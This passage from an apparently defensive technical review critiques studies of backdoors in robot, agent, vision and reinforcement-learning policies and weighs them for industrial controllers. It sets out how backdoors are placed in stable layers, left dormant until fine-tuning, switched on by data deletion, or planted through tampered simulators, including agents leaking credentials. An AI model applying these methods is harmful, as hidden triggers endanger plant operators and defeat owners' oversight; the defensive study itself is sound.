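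A task success rate near zero does not mean that the robot did what the attacker wanted. The ASR formula counts every failed task the same way, whether the arm stops, misses the object by two centimetres or throws it across the room. The team trained the models towards a chosen wrong movement, but the ASR does not measure whether the arm made it. A plot of the arm's path shows that fine-tuning partly corrected the triggered movement, although the path still differed visibly from the normal one. The attacker's chosen action may therefore wear off faster than the ASR suggests, because a small error is enough to spoil a grasp.

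For the distillation column, an attack success rate of this kind would show that the controller fails at its task when the trigger occurs, but not that it moves the valves to positions the attacker chose.

The formula also treats general damage to the model as an effect of the trigger. On the LIBERO tasks that vary the goal, the OpenVLA model with BadVLA's backdoor succeeded in 75.5% of runs without the trigger and 67.8% with it. The trigger lowered success by only 7.7 points, but the ASR is 22.9% because the formula compares the triggered runs with an unmodified model, which succeeded 95.5% of the time. Some of BadVLA's remaining 31.7% therefore comes from general damage rather than the backdoor, so the gap between the two attacks is probably a little wider than it looks.

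### The physical trials

The unmodified arm performed poorly, succeeding in 46% of attempts at knocking an object over, 24% with the towel and 18% with the box. With the trigger object on the table, it averaged 29.0%, against 5.3% for the backdoored model. In 100 attempts with the trigger present, the unmodified arm would fail about 71 times and the backdoored arm about 95 times. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 24 of the backdoored arm's 95 failures, although the ASR is 79.8%.

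A plant would not put an arm that fails seven times out of ten into service, and an observer would not find another failure suspicious. The result is evidence that the trigger still affected a real arm, with real lighting and a real camera, after clean fine-tuning. It is unknown whether the trigger would affect a reliable robot equally, but the simulated OpenVLA tests suggest that it might, since the unmodified model was reliable there. The SpatialVLA tests have the same weakness as the arm test, because the unmodified model succeeded in fewer than 30% of runs on three of its four tasks.

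The paper's main text does not give the number of trials behind the physical rates, so it is unclear how reliable they are. All the rates are whole percentages. Unless the team rounded them, rates such as 43%, 17% and 7% must each come from 100 trials or a multiple of 100. If every condition had at least 100 trials, testing three models on three tasks, with and without the trigger, would take at least 1,800 trials. That is a lot of work for one arm but feasible.

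On that assumption, the drops under INFUSE are too large to be due to chance. In the towel task, for example, success fell from 24 in 100 to 6 in 100. BadVLA's drop in the same task, from 24 to 18, could easily be due to chance, so its ASR of 25.0% may not reflect a backdoor. If the rates come from much smaller samples, even some of the INFUSE results would be uncertain.

The main text also gives no number of steps or demonstrations for the users' fine-tuning, which Zhou and colleagues call extensive. Their claim that the backdoor remains effective after "arbitrary" fine-tuning goes further than tests on a handful of task sets can support.

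### Why the backdoor lasted

In a vision-language-action model, a vision backbone turns images into numerical features, and a small projector converts those features into a form the language model can use. The language model combines them with the instruction, and an action head turns the result into movements. Another small projector feeds in the robot's joint positions.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much each part of the model changes when a user fine-tunes it: how far its weights moved, how far the weights that most affect the task moved, and how much its output changed for the same input. The vision backbone, its projector and the language model, which together contain most of the model's weights, changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the joint-position projector. These stable parts probably change little because they already do their general work well, and a new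 task mostly requires new movements.

The team planted the backdoor only in the stable parts and left the others alone. To test whether the location mattered, it also planted one across the whole model and one only in the parts that change most. After the same clean fine-tuning on the LIBERO tasks, the average ASR was:

- 95.3% with the backdoor in the stable parts
- 42.2% with the backdoor spread over the whole model
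- 10.8% with the backdoor in the parts that change most.

Even the 10.8% is an overestimate. On the LIBERO tasks that vary the objects, the third version succeeded in 76.0% of runs without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger didn't lower the success rate, but the formula still gives an ASR of 15.3% because the model did worse than the unmodified one with or without the trigger. Fine-tuning seems to have removed this backdoor almost completely.

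The 42.2% is harder to explain, because the training that planted this version also changed the stable parts. A likely reason is that a backdoor trained into the whole network relies on several parts working together, so it weakens when fine-tuning changes any of them. A backdoor confined to the stable parts has to work with the other parts as they are. Fine-tuning changed the action head most, but the backdoor behind it still worked, so a plant that trains only the last layers of a controller may not disconnect a backdoor further back. Replacing the action head with an untrained one would be a harsher test, which the comparison did not include.

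The attacker is assumed not to know the user's fine-tuning tasks, but Zhou and colleagues found the stable parts by fine-tuning on the same four LIBERO task sets and real-robot data that they later used to test persistence. A real attacker would have to use other tasks and hope that the user's fine-tuning changed the same parts. That seems reasonable because some parts change so much more than others, but the experiment did not test it.

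A backdoor in a stable part of the model can still weaken during fine-tuning, as BadVLA shows. This attack works mainly through the vision part, which is one of the stable parts. In the original tests on OpenVLA, its ASR averaged 96% to 98%, depending on the trigger, and according to the abstract of *BadVLA*, the attack withstands fine-tuning. In the INFUSE tests, its ASR fell to 31.7%. One difference is that the attacker in BadVLA controls the training and keeps the vision part frozen while the other parts learn the task, whereas the users in the INFUSE tests trained without that restriction. BadVLA also makes the vision part produce unfamiliar features when the trigger appears, which leads the rest of the model to behave erratically instead of making a particular wrong movement it was taught. Further training may teach the rest of the model to cope with unfamiliar features, though neither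 team tested this explanation.

The INFUSE team ran BadVLA itself and had a reason to want BadVLA to score low, so an independent comparison would help. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence, tests it on models poisoned with each attack, and describes INFUSE as the one that persists after fine-tuning on clean data. That is some support, but the description may only repeat the INFUSE team's claim. When the INFUSE paper, *Inject Once Survive Later*, appeared in February 2026, its project page listed the code as "Coming Soon".

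### Resetting part of the model

The team also tried to remove the backdoor by resetting some of the model's modules, the blocks of weights that make it up. Resetting 5% of them lowered the average ASR from 95.3% to 94.6%, and resetting 20% lowered it to 90.4%. Clean performance fell from 95.0% to 93.2%. The test is weak evidence of how hard the backdoor is to remove, because the description omits how the team chose the modules and what state it returned them to. If the team chose the modules that had changed most during fine-tuning, it would mostly have reset parts that never held the backdoor.

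A user who has a trustworthy earlier copy of the same model could go much further and restore all of the stable parts. Such a copy may exist for a public model, but a plant that buys a proprietary controller usually has only the supplier's file to restore from.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that defenders look for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning. Their measurements make this seem unpromising, since the same modules also change little in a clean model. The modules' stability would therefore do little to reveal a backdoor.

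Degrading the camera images did not help much either. The ASR was still 87.5% under strong image compression and 91.5% under the heaviest random noise. In a plant, the equivalent defence would be to smooth sensor signals or add noise to them. This could work better against a trigger that depends on exact values than against a whole object, which is still recognisable in a poor picture.

### A persistence claim without a measurement

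Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, make a related gradient argument for why a backdoor might last. One version of their attack on OpenVLA hides the backdoor in dormant neurons, which hardly respond during normal tasks. They estimate that these neurons make up about 1.8% of the weights that fine-tuning can change. Clean training mostly updates active neurons, they argue, so it should leave the dormant ones unchanged and the backdoor should persist.

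ATAAT offers a hypothesis about persistence but reports no experiment that tests it. Its main results describe the model immediately after the backdoor was inserted, with no clean training afterwards.

Some of their other results cast doubt on the hypothesis. They write that their method perfectly preserves the model's normal abilities because it changes nothing that normal tasks use. But on the LIBERO tasks that vary the table layout, the backdoored model succeeded in 78.1% of normal runs, against a separately reported clean baseline of 91.5%. If the two figures are comparable, the changed neurons do affect normal behaviour, so clean training would produce errors that involve those neurons and would start to correct the neurons. A new task could also activate neurons that were dormant in the old ones. A pruning defence, which removes neurons, lowered the attack's success rate from 94.5%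 to 73.4%, so the buyer might have a more direct remedy than fine-tuning.

The team already had the backdoored model and several LIBERO task sets, so it could have measured this with little extra work by fine-tuning the model on one of the sets and repeating the attack.

### Backdoors in language-model agents

Research on language-model agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands, has followed backdoors through more stages of training than any of the robot studies. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who downloads a model, fine-tunes it on examples of good software work, and then trains it further with reinforcement learning on tasks of the same kind. The released model contains a backdoor that makes it send private credentials to the attacker when a certain text appears. As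 with INFUSE, the attacker has no access to the developer's data.

Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 100 triggered situations in which the model issues exactly the attacker's command, a much stricter measure than counting failed tasks. At release it was 100% for all three model sizes. The team also tested a strengthened backdoor, for which the attacker trains the model further before release to make the backdoor last longer.

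| Model size | Plain backdoor, after fine-tuning | Plain backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the plain backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. Zhan and colleagues report a few increases during reinforcement learning, such as from 6% to 12% on the largest model when the trigger appeared early in a task. With 100 test situations, that rise could be due to chance.

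The backdoor's stability under reinforcement learning may be due more to the settings than to the method. The supervised stage ran for 3,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005, and the reinforcement-learning stage ran for 150 updates at 0.0000005 or less. If both stages used the same kind of optimiser, in which each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, reinforcement learning could move a weight only about 1/2,000 as far. A longer or faster stage might have eroded the backdoor, as millions of steps did in UNIDOOR.

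To explain why some backdoors last longer, the team looked at what a single clean training step does to the backdoor. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's command. Let g_b be the gradient of that loss, g_c the gradient of the developer's clean training, and η the learning rate. After one clean step, the backdoor loss is approximately

L − η (g_b · g_c)

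If the two gradients are at right angles, their product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor unchanged, as in the two-input policy whose second reading never varied. If the product is negative, the step raises the loss and weakens the backdoor, and if it is positive, the developer's training reinforces the backdoor. The product was negative for the plain backdoors at all three sizes, which fits their steep fall during fine-tuning, and slightly positive for the strengthened ones. The approximation holds for one small step, and both gradients change during training, so it cannot predict the whole course of fine-tuning.

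The backdoor's starting strength also mattered. Among variants with similar gradient products, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. A low result for a simple backdoor is therefore weak evidence of how one designed to last would perform. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks Under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues) likewise reports that simple backdoors weaken as users update a model, and that most earlier work had measured them only at release. Similarly, in the robot tests, a classic attack that only adds poisoned examples to the training data kept an ASR of just 7.8% on OpenVLA.

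The most useful experiment for a buyer is a small one in an appendix. The team continued fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model on the same data for another 3,100 updates, and the ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. Further training on the same data left it at 16%. When the team switched to about 4,900 examples that the model had never trained on, the ASR dropped to 2%. BackdooRL's backdoors also stopped weakening during fine-tuning that presumably kept reusing the same 1,000 games. New data may therefore weaken a backdoor much more than extra passes over old data. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the new examples were failed attempts at software tasks while the old ones were successful, and the new-data run was longer. The team also didn't check how well the model still worked afterwards.

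A buyer might also have noticed a problem with the largest model earlier. Planting the backdoor cut the number of test problems that the 30-billion-weight model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. An ordinary acceptance test would reveal that loss if the buyer knew how well the clean model performed.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack earlier in the supply chain. The attacker only places text on the web, which the developer then collects as pretraining data. The team trained models from scratch on data containing 0.1% poisoned text, then put them through three clean stages of supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning. The attack counts as successful if the model issues the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. With a trigger that occurs naturally on the target's computers, the largest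 model's attack success rate (ASR) was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. With a rare string that the attacker has to place where the model will read it, the ASR after the third stage was 10.5%.

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes sense for a computer, where a single bad command can do all the damage. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a 92.7% success rate over 32 attempts would mean about 8% per attempt. A distillation column responds slowly, so one wrong valve position lasting a few seconds would hardly disturb it. The success rate per attempt is more relevant there, and it could be too low to matter.

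### Small controllers without a stable backbone

A policy for the column could be much smaller than OpenVLA. A network that takes 20 sensor readings, has two hidden layers of 64 units and outputs two valve positions has about 5,600 weights, less than a millionth as many. It has no vision backbone or language model that learned general skills elsewhere. Every layer was trained to run this type of column, and fine-tuning for a new site could change all of them by similar amounts. The network may therefore have no layers that fine-tuning barely changes, which is where INFUSE hides its backdoor.

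Small size doesn't make a controller safe, however. The policies in BAFFLE and UNIDOOR were also small compared with these robot models, and they kept at least part of their backdoors without any special placement.

The evidence on whether larger models retain backdoors better is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that the ASR with the natural trigger rose from 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. They suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Zhan and colleagues found no such trend, and their 30-billion-weight model kept less of the plain backdoor than their 7-billion-weight one. Even a model with 0.6 billion weights is about 100,000 times the size of the column's policy, so extending either result that far down would be guesswork.

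An operator, or a researcher with a simulated column, could easily test whether a small controller has a stable part. They could fine-tune a clean controller for several simulated sites and record how much each layer changes. If the first layer barely changes, it is a stable part. Plants can also create one themselves by training only the last layers, which leaves the earlier ones more stable than any in the INFUSE tests. Fine-tuning all the weights should be safer in this respect, but it is no guarantee, given the 95.3% for OpenVLA.

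INFUSE applies most directly to plants that use vision-language-action models, for example on arms that pack or sort goods. The next closest case is the shared controllers that researchers want for buildings. Such a controller would need a large general part that stays nearly the same from site to site, and a backdoor in that part would reach every buyer.

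## Backdoors that appear only after the buyer's own training

Some backdoors are dormant on delivery and become active only through the buyer's own training, even though the buyer's data are clean and the attacker does nothing more. The backdoor that Zhou and colleagues planted in INFUSE, by contrast, worked from release and survived fine-tuning because fine-tuning hardly changed the parts of the policy that held it. A tester who put the right object in front of the robot before fine-tuning would have seen it fail.

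A small policy shows how training can switch on a response to something its data never contain. Suppose the policy computes a valve adjustment as

u = v·(a₁·x₁ + a₂·x₂) + c·x₂

where, as in the earlier two-input policy, x₂ stays at 0 in normal operation and x₂ = 1 is the trigger. The supplier delivers it with v = 1, a₁ = 1, a₂ = 5 and c = −5. The two trigger terms cancel, so u equals x₁ with or without the trigger. Even a tester who knew the trigger would find nothing wrong.

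Suppose the plant's valve needs 1.5 times the adjustment it needed in the simulator. Fine-tuning in small steps raises v and a₁ together until their product is 1.5 and each is about 1.22. The plant's data again leave a₂ and c, the weights on x₂, unchanged. The trigger now adds 5 × 1.22 − 5, or about 1.1. It would add the full 5 at a plant that needed four times the adjustment, and nothing at a plant that matched the simulator exactly. A large difference between plant and simulator, which might erase an ordinary backdoor, therefore activates this one.

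The International Electrotechnical Commission standard *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024) sets out factory and site acceptance tests that demonstrate that an automation system meets its specification. If a plant runs those tests on the delivered weights and fine-tunes afterwards, the results apply to a model that is no longer in service. Tests at delivery have at least some chance of triggering a backdoor that is already active, but no choice of test inputs will reveal a dormant one at that stage.

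### Poison-then-Hide: fine-tuning a camera model

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on vision encoders, which do the same job as the vision backbone of a robot model. Developers often download an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tune it for their own images. The attacker releases such an encoder and cannot touch the buyer's data or training, but needs to guess the buyer's type of task and collect some similar images.

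The attacker trains the encoder on both the expected task and the backdoor, then trains it further to suppress the triggered response before release. The buyer's fine-tuning brings the response back. The team fine-tuned every layer, which defeats some older attacks. One such attack relies on the buyer freezing part of the network, and its success rate fell from 99% to 0% when all layers were trained.

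The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The images showed house numbers, aerial scenes and tissue samples. The models were two sizes of ResNet, a common image network, and CLIP, a larger network.

| Model and buyer's task | ASR at release | ASR after fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
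| ResNet-18, house numbers (10 classes) | 7.2% | 54.1% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50, aerial scenes (45 classes) | 0.01% | 87.1% | 92.9% |
| CLIP, aerial scenes (45 classes) | 6.1% | 60.4% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-50, tissue samples (2 classes) | 57.6% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
| CLIP, tissue samples (2 classes) | 12.9% | 73.3% | 99.3% |

The ASR figures for tissue samples overstate the attack's success because the attacker's class was "no tumour" and the ASR includes images that really show no tumour. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a stricter rate, which counts only images of other classes that the trigger moves into the attacker's class. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an ASR of 91.9% but a stricter rate of 71.8% on tissue from a hospital outside the training data.

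Before fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 encoder classified 2.1% of the aerial scenes correctly, about what guessing among 45 classes would achieve. It could not yet do the buyer's task, so a low ASR at that point is little evidence of how well the attacker hid the backdoor. This is arguably worse for the buyer, who cannot run the relevant test at delivery. Suppression also seems to matter less to the final result than the paper's title suggests. In the house-number test, the final ASR was 52% without suppression training and 59% with it.

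The paper doesn't report how often the trigger fools a clean encoder after the same fine-tuning. The team designed the trigger to mislead fine-tuned models that contain no backdoor, so some of the 87.1% could come from the trigger alone. Two other results suggest that this share is small. The ASR fell to zero when the buyer's data included correctly labelled clean copies of all the images the attacker had poisoned, and it was 6.7% after a repair that used a clean encoder as a reference, followed by more fine-tuning.

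Having to guess the buyer's task limits the attacker. An attacker who prepared with one collection of aerial images still reached a stricter rate of 87.5% on ResNet-50 when the buyer used a different collection. But a backdoor prepared on photographs of house numbers almost vanished when the buyer fine-tuned on handwritten digits, even though the ten classes were the same and only the look of the images had changed. The stricter rate was 0.04%, and the model read the digits with 99.4% accuracy.

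### Seven defences

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences, mostly on ResNet-50 with the aerial scenes. Two try to detect a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger. Neither flagged any of the five released encoders. One flagged one of the five fine-tuned models but identified the wrong classes, and the other flagged none. A third defence filters suspicious inputs, but it rejected 79% to 89% of clean images, so no plant could use it.

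One repair method, pruning neurons that respond weakly to clean images, cut the ASR of the fine-tuned model from 87.1% to 20.1%, but it also cut accuracy to 61.7%. Further clean fine-tuning raised accuracy to 92.4% and the ASR to 47.6%. Another method trains the suspect encoder to imitate a reference encoder. It reduced the ASR below 4% every time, but later fine-tuning raised it to between 6.7% and 47.5%. The ASR rose less with a clean reference encoder, which a plant buying a proprietary controller probably won't have. A third repair method left the ASR at 81.5% after fine-tuning.

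CLIP-Inspector, a defence made for CLIP, was the exception. It flagged all five attacked CLIP models, and its repair cut the attack success rate to 2.2% with accuracy still at 95.1%. The paper doesn't report how many clean models the method would flag, so the detection result is incomplete.

### How near a plant is to this case

A plant could face this attack where a camera feeds a controller, for example on an arm that sorts parts or a line that rejects defective ones. An integrator might well download a public encoder for such a job and fine-tune it. The ENEOS column has no camera in its control loop, and the experiment does not show that the method works on a policy that reads levels and temperatures.

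Even a controller that uses a camera differs from the models tested. Those models sorted still images into classes, whereas a controller chooses actions one after another, and its mistakes change what the camera sees next. The trigger was also added directly to the image files and never shown to a camera. On one collection of aerial images, random noise cut accuracy from 89.5% to 74.1% and the attack success rate from 93.9% to 36.3%, so dirt, glare and a cheap lens might weaken the trigger considerably. A trigger designed for a camera might work better.

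Training only part of the network may not protect the buyer. In a test on the house numbers, the buyer used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here 2.5% of the total. The attack success rate was still 55.0%. This was a single run on the smallest model, but many plants would choose light adaptation like this.

### UBA-ORL: removing data instead of adding it

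In offline reinforcement learning, the buyer can activate a backdoor by deleting records and retraining. In *UBA-ORL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who contributes data to a shared training set. The attacker uploads two batches of records that contain the same trigger. One batch teaches a harmful response to the trigger and the other teaches the normal response, so the trained policy reacts only weakly. The attacker then asks the organisation that holds the data to delete the second batch, as a contributor might for privacy reasons. The next version of the policy learns from the harmful batch without the normal one to offset it.

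The team used two of BAFFLE's simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, and three learning algorithms. The attacker's records made up 10% of the data in five of the six combinations and 15% in the sixth. The study measures the loss from the trigger, which is the share of the return that disappears when the trigger is present for up to 10 consecutive steps. It does not report an attack success rate. Each figure below averages 100 runs of the robot.

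| Robot and algorithm | Return without trigger, before → after deletion | Return with trigger, before → after | Loss from trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 3646 → 3637 | 3473 → 2703 | 4.8% → 25.7% |
| Hopper, BCQ | 3443 → 3595 | 2780 → 1969 | 19.2% → 45.2% |
| Hopper, IQL | 3600 → 2825 | 2664 → 1715 | 26.0% → 39.3% |
| Walker2d, TD3+BC | 3272 → 3116 | 3141 → 2330 | 4.0% → 25.2% |
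| Walker2d, BCQ | 1716 → 2654 | 1822 → 1777 | −6.2% → 33.1% |
| Walker2d, IQL | 1712 → 1438 | 1494 → 974 | 12.7% → 32.3% |

The average loss rose from 10.1% to 33.5%. The rows for TD3+BC fit the intended attack best, since the trigger did little before deletion but removed about a quarter of the return afterwards, and performance without the trigger barely changed. The other rows fit less clearly. For Hopper with IQL, the trigger already reduced the return by 26% before deletion, which the team counts as a failure to hide the backdoor under any test with a tolerance below 26%. For Walker2d with BCQ, the loss grew because the policy became much better without the trigger, while the return with the trigger hardly changed.

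Deleting any data changes a policy, so the team also deleted an equal number of ordinary records as a control. Averaged over the six combinations, the trigger reduced return by 336 points before any deletion, 200 after the ordinary deletion and 966 after the attacker's. This is good evidence that it mattered which records were deleted. However, the paper reports no repeated training runs, and offline reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, so the individual rows are less reliable than the overall pattern.

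A longer attack does more harm but is easier to notice. With the trigger repeated every 10 steps, the average loss was 18% before deletion and 76% after. For Walker2d with TD3+BC, the loss was above 50% both before and after deletion.

In the main experiments, the team trained a new policy from scratch on the records left after deletion. Retraining from scratch gives no protection against a backdoor that can be learned again from the training data. The team also tried editing the existing policy to remove the influence of the deleted records, which takes less compute. In the three combinations tested, the loss after deletion was between 25% and 33%.

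The team tested no defence but suggests checking how a policy responds to triggers immediately before and after each deletion, which requires some idea of what the trigger might be. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) reports the same kind of activation by deletion in image classifiers, so the effect is not limited to walking robots.

This attack is further from present plant practice than Poison-then-Hide. Yokogawa built the Yokkaichi simulator from the customer's own process history, which leaves no obvious place for an outside contributor. The attacker also needs the right to withdraw one chosen batch of data while the other stays. Wang and colleagues point out that the attack is impossible in this form if a supplier deletes either all of a contributor's data or none of it.

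This scenario would become more realistic if suppliers trained one controller on pooled records from many sites, as researchers hope to do for buildings. A departing customer might ask for its data back under the contract, and engineers often discard records from a faulty sensor or an obsolete product grade. Those deletions seem routine, and a plant might not think to test the retrained controller as a new product.

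### Testing after every change

Both studies support testing the controller at delivery and again after each adaptation. Adaptation should include changes that involve no training, and also attempts at repair, because the ASR in Poison-then-Hide rebounded when the buyer trained a cleaned model again.

Quantization is one of these. It stores the weights with fewer digits so that a model can run on a small computer, such as an edge controller. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant at full precision and activate only in the compressed model, and *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) shows that checks on the original model cannot establish that the model the buyer deploys is free of backdoors. Compression can also make a backdoor detector fail. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), one detection method still worked after compression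 on a set of traffic signs but failed completely on another set of images. None of this evidence comes from control policies, but running the acceptance test on the compressed model takes little extra effort.

A test that finds no backdoor after one round of fine-tuning doesn't show that none will appear after the next. *All-in-One* (2026) fine-tuned the same tampered language model on two harmless datasets. On programming exercises, the backdoor's success rate reached 14% after 200 steps and was back at zero by step 400. On encyclopedia text, it reached 93% within 100 steps and stayed high. The attack was not designed to respond to fine-tuning, and it is not known which property of the data made the difference. A plant that retrains on new data every season would have to test for backdoors each time.

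Official guidance supports a second acceptance test after on-site training but doesn't quite require one. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in several other countries, tells operators to test and evaluate AI models continuously. It warns that models and their data can be manipulated, and that models lose accuracy as a process changes. The IEC standard has a clause on adapting the tests when someone modifies an existing system, but it excludes advanced process control and security from its scope. A trained policy that sets valve positions could easily count as advanced process control, so a buyer who wants a second acceptance test should write it into the contract.

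Such a test would still miss many backdoors, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. If one operating situation in 100,000 contains the trigger and the plant tries 10,000 situations at random, the chance that none of them contains it is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Ordinary performance figures won't reveal the backdoor either. The fine-tuned encoders in Poison-then-Hide were accurate on normal images, and the Walker2d policy trained with BCQ scored 55% higher after the deletion that activated its backdoor, so a plant would think the update had succeeded.

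Testing the controller on the same unusual inputs before and after fine-tuning might catch some cases, since a dormant backdoor changes the controller's responses when it becomes active. But fine-tuning is also meant to change responses, so the tester would need a way to tell intended changes from unintended ones.

Monitoring during operation avoids the problem of choosing test inputs, because the monitor is already running if the trigger ever arrives. *TMT* (2026) presents a detector for vision-language-action models that monitors the policy's internal signals while the robot works. The paper reports that the detector caught every backdoor activation in real-robot tests with no false alarms. The detector has to raise the alarm before the robot does damage, which is harder for an arm holding a knife than for a column that takes minutes to drift.

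## Daze: from simulator to physical robots, and the effect of domain randomization

The Yokkaichi policy learned on a simulated distillation column before it controlled the real one, a step called sim-to-real transfer. This step changes the readings that reach the policy, so it might break a backdoor even without further training.

No simulator matches its plant exactly, and a policy from a simulator usually does somewhat worse on the real equipment than the best possible policy would. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, define this loss, the sim-to-real gap, as

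gap(π) = V(π*) − V(π)

where π is the policy from the simulator, π* is the best possible policy for the real plant, and V is the average return on that plant.

Domain randomization tries to shrink the gap by training on many simulated plants. At the start of each episode, the software draws a plant at random, for example a column with a slightly different feed, heat loss or valve friction. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average return over all these plants:

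π_DR = arg max_π E[V_M(π)], with M drawn from ν

Here M is one simulated plant, ν is the distribution of simulated plants, V_M(π) is the policy's average return on plant M, and E is the average over plants. Chen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the gap grows more slowly than the length of a run, so the loss per step shrinks as runs get longer. One condition is that the real plant is among the simulated ones. Their proof concerns policies with memory, which can infer the kind of plant from recent readings and adapt to it.

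### How transfer and randomization could affect a backdoor

Real sensors add noise, delays and calibration errors that a simulator may lack, so a trigger that depends on precise values might fail on the real column. Domain randomization could remove the backdoor during training if the random conditions sometimes include the trigger. The attacker's action would then lower the return on some simulated plants, and training would correct it.

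If the random conditions never include the trigger, the average contains no penalty for the attacker's action, just as clean fine-tuning data produce no gradient against it. Randomization may even help an attacker who has interfered with the training. Let β be the share of training time in which the trigger is present. Training then maximises roughly

(1 − β) · V_normal + β · V_trigger

where the two V terms are the returns without and with the trigger. The attacker arranges matters so that V_trigger is highest when the policy gives the attacker's response. A policy that can distinguish the two conditions can maximise both terms at once, so the backdoor need not cost any clean performance. A policy that has learned to adapt to many plants may simply treat the trigger as one more plant with its own best actions. Varying the plants would also teach it to give the triggered response under many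 conditions, probably including those of the real plant.

### Daze in simulation

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Daze, an attack that plants a backdoor that carries over from simulation to physical robots. The attacker publishes a tampered simulator that occasionally shows the trigger, then disturbs the simulated robot's movements unless the policy responds as the attacker wants. The developer who trains in it may be honest, and could be the plant's supplier or the plant's own engineers retraining a controller from scratch.

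Earlier attacks of this kind had to read or change the rewards, which the developer's own software often computes outside the simulator. Daze doesn't need access to the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, for nearly any task of practical interest, the best possible policy in the tampered simulator always responds to the trigger as the attacker intended and is also the best possible policy when the trigger is absent. Real training only approximates this ideal, but better training seems to come closer to it. In three simulated benchmark tasks, the learning algorithm PPO produced policies with attack success rates of 92.4% to 98.5%. Another algorithm, TD3, produced policies that earned higher returns without the trigger in all three tasks and had attack success rates of 99.5% to 100%. A developer therefore can't expect a more capable learning algorithm to remove the backdoor.

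The attack success rate (ASR) in these tests is the share of situations in which the triggered policy's action is within 0.2 of the attacker's action on every output. Each output runs from −1 to 1, so 0.2 is a tenth of the full range.

The two tasks for physical robots use images from a depth camera, which measures distance. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot called a Turtlebot2 must wait for another Turtlebot2 to pass before crossing. The attacker's action is to accelerate forwards. In Waiter, a larger robot called a Fetch carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away, and the attacker's action is to accelerate while turning left.

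| Task | ASR in simulation | Return without trigger, backdoored policy | Return without trigger, unpoisoned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 | −4.9% |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 | −11.0% |

All of these figures come from simulation and are averaged over five training runs and 100 episodes. The 92.3% and 93.2% could easily be mistaken for success rates on physical robots because Rathbun and colleagues list the two tasks under real-world environments.

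A buyer with a clean policy for comparison might notice an 11% loss in Waiter. But the returns had a standard deviation of 89.1 for the backdoored policies and 19.1 for the clean ones, so the loss could be partly chance. A developer who trains several policies would normally ship the best one, which might show no loss. An older attack, SleeperNets, reached a higher ASR in Intersection, 99.8%, but cut the return to 158.6, a drop that an acceptance test would probably catch.

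### The runs on the Turtlebot2 and the Fetch

The team then ran the backdoored policies on the real robots, using the weights from the simulator without further training. Both robots did their tasks when the trigger was absent. When a physical version of the trigger was in view, the Turtlebot2 drove into the other robot, in one case after it had already begun to stop. The Fetch spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

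The published record of these tests consists only of videos and, for each task, graphs of the robot's speed and turning during two runs, with and without the trigger. Each graph may therefore show only one triggered run. Rathbun and colleagues give no ASR for the hardware and no total number of runs. A backdoor that worked half the time would still succeed in two out of two attempts a quarter of the time. In Waiter, the robot accelerated forwards in both conditions, so only the constant left turn distinguishes the triggered run. The runs show that a backdoor from a simulator can work on a real robot, but they give almost no information about how often it does.

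The conditions for transfer were also favourable. The team built simulated rooms nearly the same size as the real ones, which had flat walls around them to keep other objects out of the images. The real images were noisier, but this had little effect on the policies' performance. A controller that a supplier builds from one plant's own process history might get a similarly close match between training and deployment, but one that has to serve many different sites would not.

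Domain randomization was limited. During training, the simulator slightly varied the trigger's position, size and image values. In Intersection, the second robot also started from random positions, waited for a random time and took one of two routes. Rathbun and colleagues report no randomization of the robots' physics, the lighting or the camera. Daze is therefore evidence that a backdoor can survive the move to physical robots, but it does not test the wide randomization that many suppliers would use.

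### Other tests on physical robots

Daze was probably not the first reinforcement-learning backdoor shown to transfer to real robots, although Rathbun and colleagues claim that it was, to the best of their knowledge. Huang, Ye and colleagues described a similar experiment in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, released in January 2026, a month before Daze. It is unclear which team ran its experiments first. Huang, Ye and colleagues trained policies entirely in a simulator and ran them on a TurtleBot3, a small robot that steers with a camera and a laser range scanner. Their attack success rate is the share of physical trials in which the robot carries out the attacker's manoeuvre after the trigger comes into view.

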